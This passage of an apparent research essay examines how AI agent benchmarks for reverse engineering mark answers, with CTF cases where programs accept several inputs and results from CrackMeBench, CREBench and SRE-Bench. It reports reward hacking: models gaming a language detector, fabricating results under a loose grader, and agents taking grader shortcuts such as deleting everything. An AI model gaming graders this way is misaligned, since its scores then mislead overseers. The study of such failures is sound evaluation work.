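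Evaluators seldom need this correction for crackmes. To estimate a model's q, an evaluator has to run the original program on a sample of the model's submissions and count how many of the accepted ones equal the key. Someone who can do that can usually run the program on all the submissions and measure s directly, which is also more precise. For model A on 100 puzzles, the standard error is 4 points with direct marking and about 10 with the corrected score, even if q is known exactly.

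The correction is still useful for reading a published score when nobody kept the submissions. If a model scored 0.40 against an exact key, its true solve rate would be 0.50 at a match rate of 0.80, and 0.80 at a match rate of 0.50. The match rate can't be below 0.40, since that would put the solve rate above 1.

### Errors at several stages

An answer can also be lost before the grader compares it with the key, because the benchmark's software has to find the answer in the agent's output and pass it on unchanged. Suppose the software finds 98% of correct answers and passes on 95% of those intact, and 90% of the intact ones equal the key. The overall q is then 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.84. This product is exact because each rate is measured only on the answers that passed the previous stage. If an evaluator instead measures each rate on all correct answers, the product is right only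 when the losses are independent. A string of odd characters is both easier to mangle and less likely to be the key the puzzle's author chose, so the losses may fall on the same answers and the true q may be somewhat higher than the product.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a similar formula for agent benchmarks in general. A benchmark's overall validity is at most V₁ × V₂ × V₃, where the factors rate the choice of tasks, the realism of simulated users and the reliability of the grading. If these are 70%, 80% and 75%, overall validity is at most 42%.

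Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem. The factors are also different kinds of quantity, and some measure agreement between raters, so dividing a score by 0.42 would not correct it. Caban could not quantify V₃ for any of the benchmarks examined, mostly because a single fixed rule graded the answers and there was no second rater to compare it with. For a crackme, the original program can serve as the second rater, because it can mark every submission independently of the key.

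### False rejection as feedback

If the benchmark reports each verdict during the run, a false rejection also affects what the agent does next. The agent has seen the program print "Correct", but the benchmark then tells it the answer is wrong. Ideally it would conclude that the puzzle has several solutions and look for another, but it might abandon a correct analysis instead.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested how agents respond to a false claim that their finished work has caused a problem. They gave 14 models 365 tasks, and the worst-affected model damaged correct work in 60% of its runs. Stronger models often damaged it after finding the evidence that supported it. The researchers designed the tasks so that the agent couldn't check the accusation. An agent with a crackme can run the program again, so the danger is probably smaller, but even an agent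 that trusts its own test may use the rest of its budget on a puzzle it has already solved.

### False rejection as a training reward

Developers also use automatic graders to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, a grader marks the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt's mark with the average for that problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt gets the same mark.

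Suppose a model solves a puzzle in half its attempts, and the puzzle has ten equally likely solutions. If the answer key lists only one of them, each attempt has a 5% chance of getting credit, and a group of eight attempts gets no credit 66% of the time. If the grader checked answers by running the program, a group would get no credit only 0.4% of the time. When one attempt does match the key, correct attempts that gave other solutions still count as failures, and training makes those solutions less likely.

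*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this loss of signal in mathematics training. Early in training, the rule-based grader found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, but only 35% actually had none. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that random grading errors scale the learning signal by q − f, which also appears in the Rogan-Gladen correction.

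Systematic grading errors can also change what a model learns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than they otherwise would have.

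With crackmes, a model could similarly learn to prefer readable strings if the keys are usually readable, which would raise its score without making it better at reverse engineering. If the puzzle's author picked the key arbitrarily from a large solution set, the model would have no such pattern to learn and would learn almost nothing from the puzzle.

It is less clear whether false rejections do lasting harm. When Egashira and colleagues trained models with a grader that rejected a common answer format, the models eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader. But the survey by Gupta and Joshi also lists a result from *TinyV* in which a model reached a final score of 51.8 when trained with the uncorrected grader and 54.5 when the researchers repaired the grader's false rejections. Nearly all the training studies in the survey use Qwen models, most of them on mathematics, and none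 trains agents on long tasks with tools.

False acceptances can do far more damage than false rejections. When Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept any output containing the word "python", one model learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. A developer who can't run the original program during training is therefore safer with a strict key than with a loose pattern, even though the strict key rejects many correct answers.

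## Puzzles in which the program accepted several answers

VuwCTF, a security contest, included a reverse-engineering puzzle called string-inspector in December 2025. The program takes a flag on the command line and prints "Flag accepted!" or "Flag rejected!". In *string-inspector*, snowbird91 (2025) describes finding a flag that the program accepted but that earned no points when submitted to the contest website.

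The program first checks the form of the flag, which must start with VuwCTF{, end with } and have exactly 13 digits in between. It then launches itself again with only the digits and divides them by 84673, one digit at a time, as in long division. The remainder must be 42, and the last seven digits of the quotient must be 0319993.

Nothing in the check restricts the quotient's higher digits. The quotient can therefore be 319993 plus any multiple of ten million, and the number N between the braces must satisfy

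N = 84673 × (319993 + 10⁷t) + 42

for some whole number t ≥ 0. Raising t by 1 adds 846,730,000,000 to N, so the 13 digits soon run out.

| t | Quotient | N, padded to 13 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 319,993 | 0027094767331 |
| 1 | 10,319,993 | 0873824767331 |
| 2 | 20,319,993 | 1720554767331 |
| 3 | 30,319,993 | 2567284767331 |
| 11 | 110,319,993 | 9341124767331 |
| 12 | 120,319,993 | 10187854767331 (14 digits, too long) |

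Twelve numbers satisfy the constraints that snowbird91 reports, one for each t from 0 to 11. This count was not checked by running the program on each number, but the write-up shows the program accepting two of them, 1720554767331 and 0027094767331. snowbird91 lists only the numbers for t = 0, 1 and 2. The script in the write-up runs t from 0 to 4 and should have printed five numbers, but the output shown stops after three.

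The puzzle's author could have spotted the problem with a rough count. There are 10¹³ strings of 13 digits, but the program checks only the remainder, which has 84,673 possible values, and the last seven digits of the quotient, which have 10⁷. That makes about 8.5 × 10¹¹ combinations, so each one matches 11.8 strings on average. The quotient has at most nine digits, and comparing all of them would have left a single answer.

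### A support ticket and a hint

snowbird91 first submitted 1720554767331, because it looked cleaner without leading zeros. When the scoreboard refused it, the player began to doubt the analysis, despite having two other candidates ready, and eventually opened a support ticket. The reply confirmed that the solution was correct but not the intended one. It also gave away that the intended flag starts with two zeros, which leaves only t = 0. The scoreboard wanted 0027094767331.

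An otherwise harmless preference for numbers without leading zeros rules out the reference solution here. Ten of the twelve numbers have no leading zero, and a player could submit all ten without scoring.

snowbird91 asked the author to include all possible flags as correct answers in future. That would work for string-inspector, since twelve strings are easy to store, but only if the author finds all twelve. A key extended with the three flags in the write-up would still refuse nine others.

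In string-inspector, the program and the scoreboard both checked the answer automatically and gave different verdicts. Researchers who test AI agents on contest puzzles usually assume that each puzzle has only one correct answer. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, and one reason they give for using such challenges is that the ground truth is "unambiguous and machine-checkable".

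### Sora, where thousands of keys earn one flag

The puzzle Sora, from the contest AUCTF 2020, accepts far more answers than string-inspector, but players who found different ones all got the same flag. The program stores the 16-character string aQLpavpKQcCVpfcg and asks for a key. According to the code that archercreat recovered, each character code c in the key must satisfy

(8c + 19) mod 61 + 65 = the code of the stored character in the same position.

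The first stored character is "a" (code 97), so (8c + 19) mod 61 must be 32. For the letter "t" (code 116), 8 × 116 + 19 = 947, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 61. For the digit "7" (code 55), 8 × 55 + 19 = 459, which also leaves 32, so either character can start the key.

Two codes give the same result exactly when they differ by a multiple of 61, because 8 and 61 have no common factor. The printable characters other than the space have codes 33 to 126. Each code from 33 to 65 has a partner 61 places higher, while the codes from 66 to 93 have none. The stored string allows two characters in each of the first fifteen positions and only "G" in the last. The number of 16-character keys that pass is therefore 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Longer keys may pass too, since the recovered check ignores any characters after the sixteenth.

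Three players published three different keys:

- archercreat submitted try_7o"%rea."0(G, one of the keys that the solver script listed.
- apoirrier's write-up of the same puzzle (2020) gives try_to_break_meG. The script tried only codes 65 to 121, a range too short to contain two codes that differ by 61, so it could find only one key.
- T1m3-m4ch1n3 (2020), in *AUCTF 2020*, took the lowest matching code at each position and got 75<"72"%5($."0(G.

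The readable key shows what the author intended, except for the odd "G" at the end. Code 10, the newline character, also satisfies the last condition. The author probably encoded "try_to_break_me" together with the newline that pressing Enter adds. The players' scripts probably found "G" instead because they tried only printable characters. If the contest had stored that phrase as the flag, none of the three published keys would have matched it.

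The contest kept the flag in a file on its own server. A player who runs the program on their own computer can test a key but can't get the flag, and the program contains a message saying so. The server runs the same check and, for any key that passes, prints auctf{that_w@s_2_ezy_29302}. All three players received that string, so the scoreboard needed to store only one answer.

This works only if the flag doesn't depend on the key. *Sakura*, a walkthrough of another contest puzzle, describes a program that reads 400 bytes, checks that groups of digits add up to the right totals, and then prints the SHA-256 hash of the input as the flag, so a second input that satisfied all the sums would produce a different flag.

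### Crackmes that leave most of the answer open

Another post on the blog binaryresearch solves five crackmes from crackmes.one, three of which accept many inputs. One of these, half-twins by m3hd1, takes two eight-character strings and accepts them if their first four characters match. The post gives hbbbpfpb with hbbbxbrp as one solution and BHAPPHAP with BHAPBBHB as another. If there is no other condition, the four shared characters and the two four-character endings can be any printable characters, which gives 95¹² solutions, or about 5 × 10²³. That is too many to list in an answer key, but one line of code can check the rule.

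Bkamp's glow wine accepts exactly 300,200 passwords made of printable characters. Each password has five characters. The second must be "@", the codes of the last three must add up to 300, and the program doesn't check the first. There are 3,160 ways to choose three printable characters with that sum, and each works with any of the 95 printable characters in first place.

The program in paypain's de_tcrack1 prints a "license" made by placing the user's input between two fixed strings, so each accepted input produces a different licence. This causes no trouble in an exercise for hobbyists, because the program has already printed "Login Complete". A contest that used the licence as its flag would have the same problem as Sakura.

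The serial-number puzzle KeyGen 2, from the student contest PicoCTF 2018, looks much stricter. In *PicoCTF 2018*, XxcoralloxX found that the key has 16 characters, each a digit or a capital letter, which the program treats as numbers from 0 to 35. The program tests twelve conditions on sums and differences of these numbers modulo 36. For example, the first two numbers must add up to 14, and the third minus the first must be 6.

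Twelve equations can't determine all sixteen characters of the key. The first character is free and determines the second to eighth and the tenth. The ninth is free and determines the eleventh. The twelfth appears in no equation, so it is also free. The thirteenth is free and determines the last three. With four free characters, the puzzle has 36⁴, or 1,679,616, valid keys. This count assumes that the program's remainders are never negative. In C, the remainder of a negative difference is negative, and under that rule the equation for the third character would reduce the count to 1,399,680.

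XxcoralloxX found two of these keys by accident. A brute-force program produced one in under a second, and a constraint solver given the same conditions ran all night and returned a different valid key. Any valid key earns the flag in this puzzle. If the contest had used one stored key as the flag, XxcoralloxX's result would have depended on which tool produced the key.

### Refusals that were correct

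A refused answer can be wrong even when the solver has good reason to believe it. In RedVelvet, from the Codegate 2018 contest, the flag is the input itself. Everhart (2018), in *Codegate*, used angr to find an input that passed most of the program's checks, but the program didn't print the flag. Everhart noticed "_l`_la" in the string and guessed that it should be "_la_la", which gave the correct answer, What_You_Wanna_Be?:)_la_la.

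Tribal (2018), in *[Codegate 2018] RedVelvet*, explains how the program tells such strings apart. After 15 checking routines, it computes the SHA-256 hash of the input and compares it with a stored value. Several inputs may pass the routines, but in practice only the author's string has the right hash. Everhart still had to guess the phrase, but could easily test the guess because the program and the scoreboard accepted the same string.

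An answer can also pass a solver's own copy of the check but fail the real one. *Ez Flag Checker* (2025), a write-up of a puzzle from the contest SECCON, describes a flag that encrypted to the right bytes in a test program, but the original program rejected it. The original program's start-up code changes one letter of the encryption key, from "expand 32-byte k" to "expanb 32-byte k", though the write-up at first suggests a difference in environment or implementation. With the changed key, the sixth character inside the braces is "2" instead of "<".

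Errors in a model of the program can produce false alternative answers. Denloob (2024) solved a puzzle called maybe-checker by translating its arithmetic for a constraint solver. The puzzle's author later pointed out that the program multiplies 32-bit values, not 8-bit ones. An 8-bit model would give four solutions, but the program accepts only one. Someone who trusted the 8-bit model could wrongly accuse the contest of rejecting three valid flags.

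In other puzzles, a rule outside the program determines which answer counts. Dock12's *Speed-Rev Bots (HackPack CTF 2023)* describes a series of levels in which angr found working passwords, but the contest required flags to contain only letters and digits. In the higher levels, angr's answers contained other characters until the player added that condition. Such a rule is fair to solvers who know it beforehand. If string-inspector's description had said that the number starts with two zeros, only one of its twelve answers would have been correct.

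The standard flag format can also help identify the intended answer. In the-winrars' *SmArT-Solver*, a constraint solver returned a flag ending in "|" instead of "}", and the player corrected it by hand because flags in that contest end with a brace. The write-up doesn't report testing the uncorrected string on the program, so it is unclear whether the program would also have accepted it or the constraint model contained a mistake.

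### Have agents been refused this way?

The players in these cases appear to have been human, and there seems to be no published case of a scoreboard refusing an AI agent's alternative answer. SpecterOps' *Time Travel Debugging with Codex* (2026) describes a refusal that looks similar, but the answer was wrong. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked for an hour and 51 minutes and used 69.5 million tokens on a puzzle from the FLARE-ON contest. It forced the program down a path that looked like success, then used a partial visual clue to infer a flag in the right style for the contest.

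The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that agents avoid the problem. Nishizaka and colleagues gave three agents 24 crackmes and counted a run as successful if it printed the correct flag or found any input that the program accepts. An agent that found an alternative answer would get credit under that rule, so there would be nothing to dispute. If the marking accepted only one exact answer, the same run would count as an ordinary failure, and few researchers would have a reason to write about it.

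### Why the cases don't give a rate

In the string-inspector case, the contest refused an answer that its own program accepted, and the arithmetic shows why. This one case disproves the assumption that a contest flag is always unambiguous, but it provides little evidence about how many other puzzles have the same fault.

Collecting more write-ups wouldn't settle this, because players choose what to publish. A player who finds the reference solution first may never learn that others exist, and one who gives up after a refusal is unlikely to write a walkthrough. Puzzles like Sora skew the picture the other way, since they accept thousands of inputs but produce no false rejections. Even the binaryresearch post, where three of five programs accept many inputs, doesn't give a reliable rate, because the blogger was demonstrating a technique on simple programs, several of which were designed to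 allow many solutions.

*Suggestions for running a CTF* ranks extra solutions as the most common problem-breaking mistake in reversing challenges, which suggests that they aren't rare, though they could still affect few puzzles. Lists of known benchmark defects are little help in estimating how many. *CTFusion* (2026) names three main limitations of NYU CTF Bench: references to unavailable network addresses, missing configuration files and missing challenge files. None concerns alternative answers, but those are easier to overlook than missing files, because people won't notice a second accepted input unless they look for one.

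Estimating how often puzzles accept more than one answer would require a set of puzzles not chosen for ambiguity and a search for a second accepted input in each. Nishizaka and colleagues' 24 crackmes would be a reasonable start, since they come from a survey of every reverse-engineering challenge in 15 contests and all run without a server. The search would be easy for the simple checks but might fail on the heavily obfuscated ones, where agents using angr often ran into more execution paths than the tool could follow. Some puzzles would therefore remain undecided, and the estimate would be a minimum.

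## How reverse-engineering benchmarks for agents mark answers

Benchmarks that reuse contest flags, such as NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, inherit any ambiguity in those flags. Four evaluations from 2026 that focus on reverse engineering use their own marking methods. Two accept any input that the original program accepts. A third uses cipher puzzles, which should have only one answer each, and the fourth gives agents much larger programs and marks their solutions by behavior. Most of these methods would credit a correct answer that the puzzle's author hadn't thought of, but none of the four papers reports how often agents gave one.

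### Letting the program decide

CrackMeBench, which David and Gervais released in May 2026, has 20 tasks. Eight are public crackmes by hobbyists, which serve only for calibration because comments and walkthroughs may have leaked their solutions. The main score comes from the other twelve, which David and Gervais generated from templates in C, Rust and Go, with a seed that determines the passwords and constants. Each of these twelve has only 17 to 54 lines of source code.

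Twelve of the 20 tasks ask for a password, five for a keygen, and three for an artifact, which is a file that the program accepts. The agent works in a sandbox without network access and puts its submission in a queue. Software outside the sandbox passes the submission to an executable oracle, which has a clean copy of the task. For a password, the oracle runs the original program and checks its exit status and output. The agent therefore gains nothing by patching its own copy, and it can't read the expected answers.

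The oracle tests a keygen on usernames that the agent hasn't seen. Even a few are enough to expose a script that only prints a memorised serial for one example. The hidden usernames aren't there to allow for alternative answers, since most of these programs calculate one serial from each username.

Each agent had five minutes per task and could make at most three submissions.

| Model | Generated tasks solved | Public tasks solved |
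|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 8 |

These are pass@3 scores, which count a run as successful if any of its first three submissions passes. The pass@1 scores are the same because, according to the paper's per-task results, the agent's first submission passed in all 29 successful runs, and the agent submitted nothing in all 31 failed runs. Kimi K2's one success on a public task came five seconds before the time limit.

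The oracle therefore never rejected an answer, as one would expect, since the prompt tells agents to test a candidate locally and submit it as soon as it works. David and Gervais name overfitting to a visible example as one of two especially visible failures, but no agent submitted a keygen that overfitted and then failed on the hidden usernames.

The run also doesn't show how many of the 29 accepted answers differed from the reference solutions. The six accepted answers on two of the tasks must match them, because one generated program compares the input with a stored string and the other checks it using only exclusive-or and bit rotation, which are both invertible.

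Four other generated tasks leave more room for a second answer. They check a password hash, a rolling checksum, a series of masked character tests, and a file protected by a toy version of RSA encryption. A short hash or checksum can give several inputs the same value, a mask may discard part of a character, and a file may contain bytes that the program never reads. If every accepted answer on these four tasks had differed from the author's, marking against an answer key would have lowered the score of GPT-5.5, which solved all four, from 11 to 7. Claude Opus 4.7 would have dropped from 7 to 5, and Kimi K2 from 5 to 4.

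The true number of differing answers could be as low as zero. David and Gervais released the run logs and the oracle's data, so someone could compare each accepted answer with the intended one, but their paper reports no such comparison.

### Contest puzzles under the same rule

In their February 2026 study of 24 contest crackmes, Nishizaka and colleagues at Ricerca Security also gave credit for any accepted input, not just the contest's flag. They gave no credit for an answer that matched only in part or only had the right format. Each agent had up to three full runs per puzzle and stopped after its first success.

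Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, solved 15 of the 24 puzzles (63%) with a decompiler and 17 (71%) without one. OpenAI's Codex CLI solved 14 (58%) in both conditions. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19 (79%) in its own web sandbox, where the researchers couldn't control which tools it had. Between them, the agents solved 21 of the puzzles.

The success rule allows alternative answers, but the agents' instructions don't mention this. The prompt asks for "the flag". It also tells the two command-line agents not to guess, and to output FLAG_NOT_FOUND if they can't find the flag with certainty. An agent that found 75<"72"%5($."0(G, one of the 32,768 keys that pass in the Sora puzzle, might well not treat this as the flag, and keep looking or give up. CrackMeBench's prompt avoids the problem by asking for a valid input that the original program accepts.

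Nishizaka and colleagues also classified the checks, which gives a rough idea of which programs are likely to have more than one correct input. Thirteen of the programs encode or encrypt the input and compare the result with a target. Nine test calculations or constraints, and two use the input to move through a series of states, as in a maze.

Those last eleven are more likely to accept several inputs. Four of them hide a known type of logic puzzle (Kakuro, Nurikabe, a coloured nonogram and a pipe puzzle), and every agent solved all four. Magazines make sure that such puzzles have only one solution, but a contest author who builds one into a program has to check this separately. A maze can have more than one route to the exit. The study doesn't report how many successful runs ended with an input other than the contest's flag.

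Jormugandr, from KalmarCTF, is one of two puzzles among the 24 that show why it matters that the grader runs the whole program. Several agents derived their answer from a decoy function that never runs, and the complete program rejects that answer. If the grader's author had made the same mistake and checked answers against a copy of the decoy, the grader would have marked it correct. Only Claude Code without a decompiler solved the puzzle, in 11 minutes.

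The other is Ez Flag Checker, the SECCON puzzle in which start-up code changes one letter of the encryption key. An oracle that ran the checking routine without the start-up code would reject the correct flag and accept a wrong one. All the agents solved this puzzle, in 7 to 23 minutes.

### Cipher puzzles with one answer and several spellings

CREBench, which Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, instead sets puzzles that mathematically have only one answer. It has 432 challenges, one for each combination of 48 ciphers, three ways of storing the key and three levels of difficulty. Each challenge is a program that reads a string of hexadecimal digits, converts it to bytes, encrypts them under a key hidden in the program, and compares the result with a stored ciphertext.

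An agent can earn 25 points for each of four sub-tasks: naming the cipher, recovering the key, writing Python code that encrypts as the program does, and finding the input that the program accepts. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4, averaged 64 points out of 100 and found the accepted input in 59% of the challenges. These are pass@3 results, which here means that the best of three whole runs counts.

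A team of three human experts scored 92, but they worked only on the 48 programs at the hardest level, while GPT-5.4's average covers all three levels. Models did worse as the difficulty rose, so the gap between the experts and GPT-5.4 on the same programs was probably wider than 28 points.

The one correct byte string can still be written in several ways, because the agent submits it as hexadecimal digits, and most programs accept the letters among these as capitals or small letters. In one run that Chen and colleagues print, GPT-5.4 submitted c881f546b582b1e36456154162efc0f8. This contains nine letters, so a program that ignores case would accept 2⁹, or 512, spellings. Some of the programs take 64 digits. On average 24 of these are letters, and a string with 24 letters has about 17 million spellings.

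Nearly all of those spellings mix capitals and small letters in a way that no tool would produce. The realistic danger is that an agent submits capitals when the key has small letters, or the reverse. Even then, CREBench reports whether the flag is correct and lets the agent submit again. GPT-5.4 focused more on the format than on capitalization. It had expected readable text, and it planned to try wrappers such as flag{...} if the benchmark rejected the bare digits, but the benchmark accepted them.

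### Which key is the right key?

The key-recovery sub-task is harder to mark. The agent is prompted to recover "the actual encryption key embedded in the binary". For a few ciphers, several keys encrypt every message identically, so an agent can find a working key that isn't the one in the binary.

DES, an encryption standard from the 1970s, is the best-known example. Each of the eight bytes in its 64-bit key contains one parity bit for detecting copying errors, and the encryption ignores these bits. Each key therefore belongs to a group of 2⁸, or 256, keys that produce the same ciphertext.

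TEA, a small cipher from 1994, has equivalent keys for a less obvious reason. It divides its 128-bit key into four 32-bit words, k₀ to k₃, and splits each message block into two halves. One of its steps changes one half by an amount calculated from the other half, v:

((v << 4) + k₀) ⊕ (v + s) ⊕ ((v >> 5) + k₁)

Here << and >> shift the bits left and right, ⊕ is exclusive-or, and s is a constant that changes from round to round. The additions wrap around at 2³². Flipping the top bit of k₀ adds or subtracts 2³¹, which changes only the top bit of the first bracket, because any carry is lost. Flipping the top bit of k₁ does the same to the last bracket. Flipping both leaves the result unchanged, because the exclusive-or cancels the two changes. The next step uses k₂ and k₃ in the same way, so each pair can be flipped independently, and every TEA key is one of four equivalent keys.

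An agent that copies the key out of the program's data will get the exact bytes. But an agent might instead pause a DES program after it has started and work backwards from the round keys, the values that DES derives from the key for each stage of encryption. DES discards the key's parity bits before deriving these, so the agent can't recover them. It can find a key that decrypts everything, but has only a 1 in 256 chance of guessing all eight parity bits.

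Refusing that key would be a false rejection if the question is meant to test whether the agent can decrypt the program's messages, because any equivalent key should then pass. But the prompt's wording better fits a request for the embedded bytes, and on that reading the refusal is correct. The paper's scoring rules, which give credit for each field the agent correctly recovers, don't specify which reading applies. Chen and colleagues have published the benchmark's code, so users can settle this before relying on the key scores.

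The effect on the overall score is small in any case. DES, TEA and DESX (a variant that adds two further keys to DES) account for 27 of the 432 challenges. If the grader rejected the key in all of them, an otherwise perfect agent would lose about one point out of 100. The strongest models appear to have lost even less. In the published results, GPT-5.4 averaged 100 on the TEA challenges and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 100 on the DES ones, which would be impossible if the grader had rejected their keys.

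Other disagreements about keys seem to have been more common. Chen and colleagues noticed that success at recovering the key had only a weak correlation with success at finding the accepted input, although decryption would normally require the key. They read through the runs and found three recurring causes:

- Some agents found the right key but submitted its bytes in the wrong order.
- Some confused the key with the initialization vector (IV), a second value that many of the programs use to start the encryption.
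- Some submitted an intermediate value that was enough to decrypt the message but wasn't the key.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to "the rigidity of our grading rules". Some of these refusals are fair. An agent that submits the IV as the key is wrong, and a key needs the right byte order to be usable. Refusing the intermediate value is more debatable, since it serves the same function as the key. This is the closest any of the four papers comes to recording a false rejection of an agent's answer, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often each cause occurred. The agents also had no chance to correct themselves, because the benchmark confirms only that it has received a key, not whether the key is right.

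The remaining sub-tasks handle alternative answers more explicitly. The grader checks the cipher's name against a list of aliases and gives 15 points for an answer in the right family that is wrong in detail, such as AES-256 for AES-128. It tests the agent's Python code on five hidden inputs and gives five points for each correct output, so two agents can both get full marks with completely different code.

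### Judging what a solution does

All the programs described so far accept or reject their input. Most software doesn't, so a benchmark built from realistic programs needs another way to decide whether an agent has understood them. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) presents SRE-Bench, which has 19 private programs averaging about 16,900 lines of code, compared with 36 for CrackMeBench's generated tasks. The researchers turned these 19 programs into 262 program files by varying the compiler settings and adding protection against analysis. Each file comes with six tasks, which makes 1,572 in total.

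The paper describes the grading as deterministic, meaning that fixed rules decide the mark without a human or a language model as judge. This doesn't imply that each task has one right answer. The researchers built a separate grader for each of five kinds of program, and most of them judge the effect of a solution:

- **Games.** Each game has six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. The agent submits a sequence of player actions, and the grader replays it to see which behaviours it triggers.
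- **Network protocols.** The agent writes a client that communicates with a live server, and the server records how many stages of the protocol the client completes.
- **Malware.** The agent writes a clean-up tool for a harmless imitation of malware. The grader infects a sandbox, runs the tool and inspects what is left.
- **Firmware.** The agent tries to take control of an emulated device, and the emulator records how far it gets.
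- **File formats.** The agent receives archives in an unknown format and has to recover the original files. The grader compares these with the originals byte for byte, along with their metadata.

Exact comparison is safe for the archives, because each one has a single set of original files. For the other four kinds, any solution with the right effect can pass. A stored answer often couldn't work, since the protocol server and the emulated device create a new secret for each session.

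Accepting any solution with the right effect makes it easier for an agent to get credit without doing the reverse engineering. Spence and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by running agents on unfinished versions of the tasks. One agent located the trigger for a hidden behaviour because the program still contained the behaviour's internal name as readable text, so the researchers removed that text. They also found that a clean-up tool could get credit by deleting everything, so they made the malware grader plant harmless data that the tool must preserve.

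Stricter rules can also reject good work. The malware grader now gives no points to a tool that modifies anything that existed before the infection. The imitation malware adds a block of text to the user's shell profile, a file of start-up commands. If a tool removed the whole block but left an extra blank line, the grader might count that as damage, although few users would.

Each program has a reference solution that scores six out of six, so the grader accepts at least one correct solution. The paper doesn't describe testing the grader on correct solutions that work differently. Outside researchers can't easily run such a test because the programs are kept private to keep them out of training data. They can only ask the benchmark's maintainers to evaluate a model.

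One experiment shows that agents lose points when they don't know what the grader will check. Spence and colleagues added one sentence to the malware prompt explaining how the grader marks the clean-up. Claude Opus 5.5 then completed all six tasks in a single run on 82.1% of program files, up from 76.3%. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the share rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%.

Malware accounts for 64 of the 262 files, so if results on the others stayed the same, the sentence raised Opus 5.5's success rate on malware by about 24 percentage points. The earlier failures were probably not strictly false rejections, since the failed tools presumably left something behind or damaged something. But some of them came from uncertainty about the requirements rather than weakness at reverse engineering.

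The table compares the marking in the four evaluations.

| Evaluation | What the agent submits | What decides | Do alternative answers pass? | What remains unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrackMeBench | a password, file or keygen | the original program or its validation routine, outside the agent's workspace | yes | how many accepted answers differed from the author's |
| Nishizaka and colleagues' 24 puzzles | a flag or an accepted input | the contest flag or the program's verdict | yes, though the prompt asks for the flag | how many successes used an input other than the flag |
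| CREBench | a cipher name, key, Python code and accepted input | a list of names, a check of each key field, five hidden inputs, and a check of the flag | yes for code and listed names; unclear for equivalent keys and capital letters | how the grader compares keys and flags, and how many workable keys it refused |
| SRE-Bench | a client, action sequence, recovered files, clean-up tool or device commands | the effect of the solution, or exact comparison for recovered files | yes, except for recovered files, which have one correct content | whether the graders accept correct solutions unlike the reference |

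### What the current scores count

SRE-Bench is the only one of the four with results for models from the second half of 2026. In the public test, which used the models' normal safeguards, GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of the rest. The size of its lead depends on how runs that produced nothing to grade are counted. Most of these runs happened because the model refused the task on safety grounds or ran out of room for text. Spence and colleagues leave them out, while the last column of the table counts them as failures.

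| Model | Files graded, of 262 | Fully solved | Share of graded files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% |

The public leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), counts ungraded files as zero, so the same runs can have different scores there and in the paper. On firmware, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 6.00 out of 6 in the paper but 5.00 on the leaderboard, because one of its six runs produced no gradable result. The project page, DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, still gives 31.5% as the best rate of full solutions, which was GPT-5.6 Sol's result before the comparison included GPT-6 Astra.

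GPT-6 Astra's 82.3% in the public test leaves out all 64 game files and all six firmware files, because none of its runs on them produced a gradable result. The missing files aren't a random sample, since games were the type of program it did worst on when OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models internally, without safeguards or a spending limit. In those tests, it fully solved about 68% of the games in a single run, compared with 88.0% of all files.

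In the internal tests, pass@4 counts a task as solved if at least one of four full runs succeeds. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 88.0% for a single run to 99.2% for pass@4. Claude Opus 5.5, with the clarified malware prompt, rose from 82.1% to 98.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 55.8% to 68.7%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 from 53.9% to 61.8%.

A high pass@4 on SRE-Bench is less useful than it looks, because the private grader was needed to tell successful runs from unsuccessful ones. GPT-6 Astra had both kinds on 69 of the 262 files. Someone with four clean-up tools for a real infection would have to find out which one works without such a grader. With a crackme, the agent can run the program on all four candidates and submit one the program accepts.

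## Evidence from programming, mathematics and tool-use tasks

Published results from reverse-engineering benchmarks don't show how often graders reject correct answers. Researchers in programming, mathematics and tool use have measured false rejections, so their figures give some idea of how large the problem can be.

The figures mix three faults. Some tasks have several correct answers but the grader stores only one, as with the contest puzzle string-inspector. Other tasks have one correct answer that can be written in several ways, such as with upper-case or lower-case hexadecimal digits. In others, the key is wrong, so even a perfect solver would fail. Running the original program to check answers to a crackme avoids all three faults, but only the figures for tasks with several correct answers help to estimate how often a single answer key rejects correct answers to puzzles with several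 accepted inputs.

### Finding an input when the source code is visible

The closest parallel to a crackme is input prediction, in which a model reads a short function and must name an input that produces a given output. *Programming Puzzles* (2021) set Python tasks of this kind, in which the solver must find a value that makes a function return True. Some of the puzzles have more than one solution. The grader checks an answer by running the function on it, so it doesn't need the reference solutions that come with over 90% of the puzzles.

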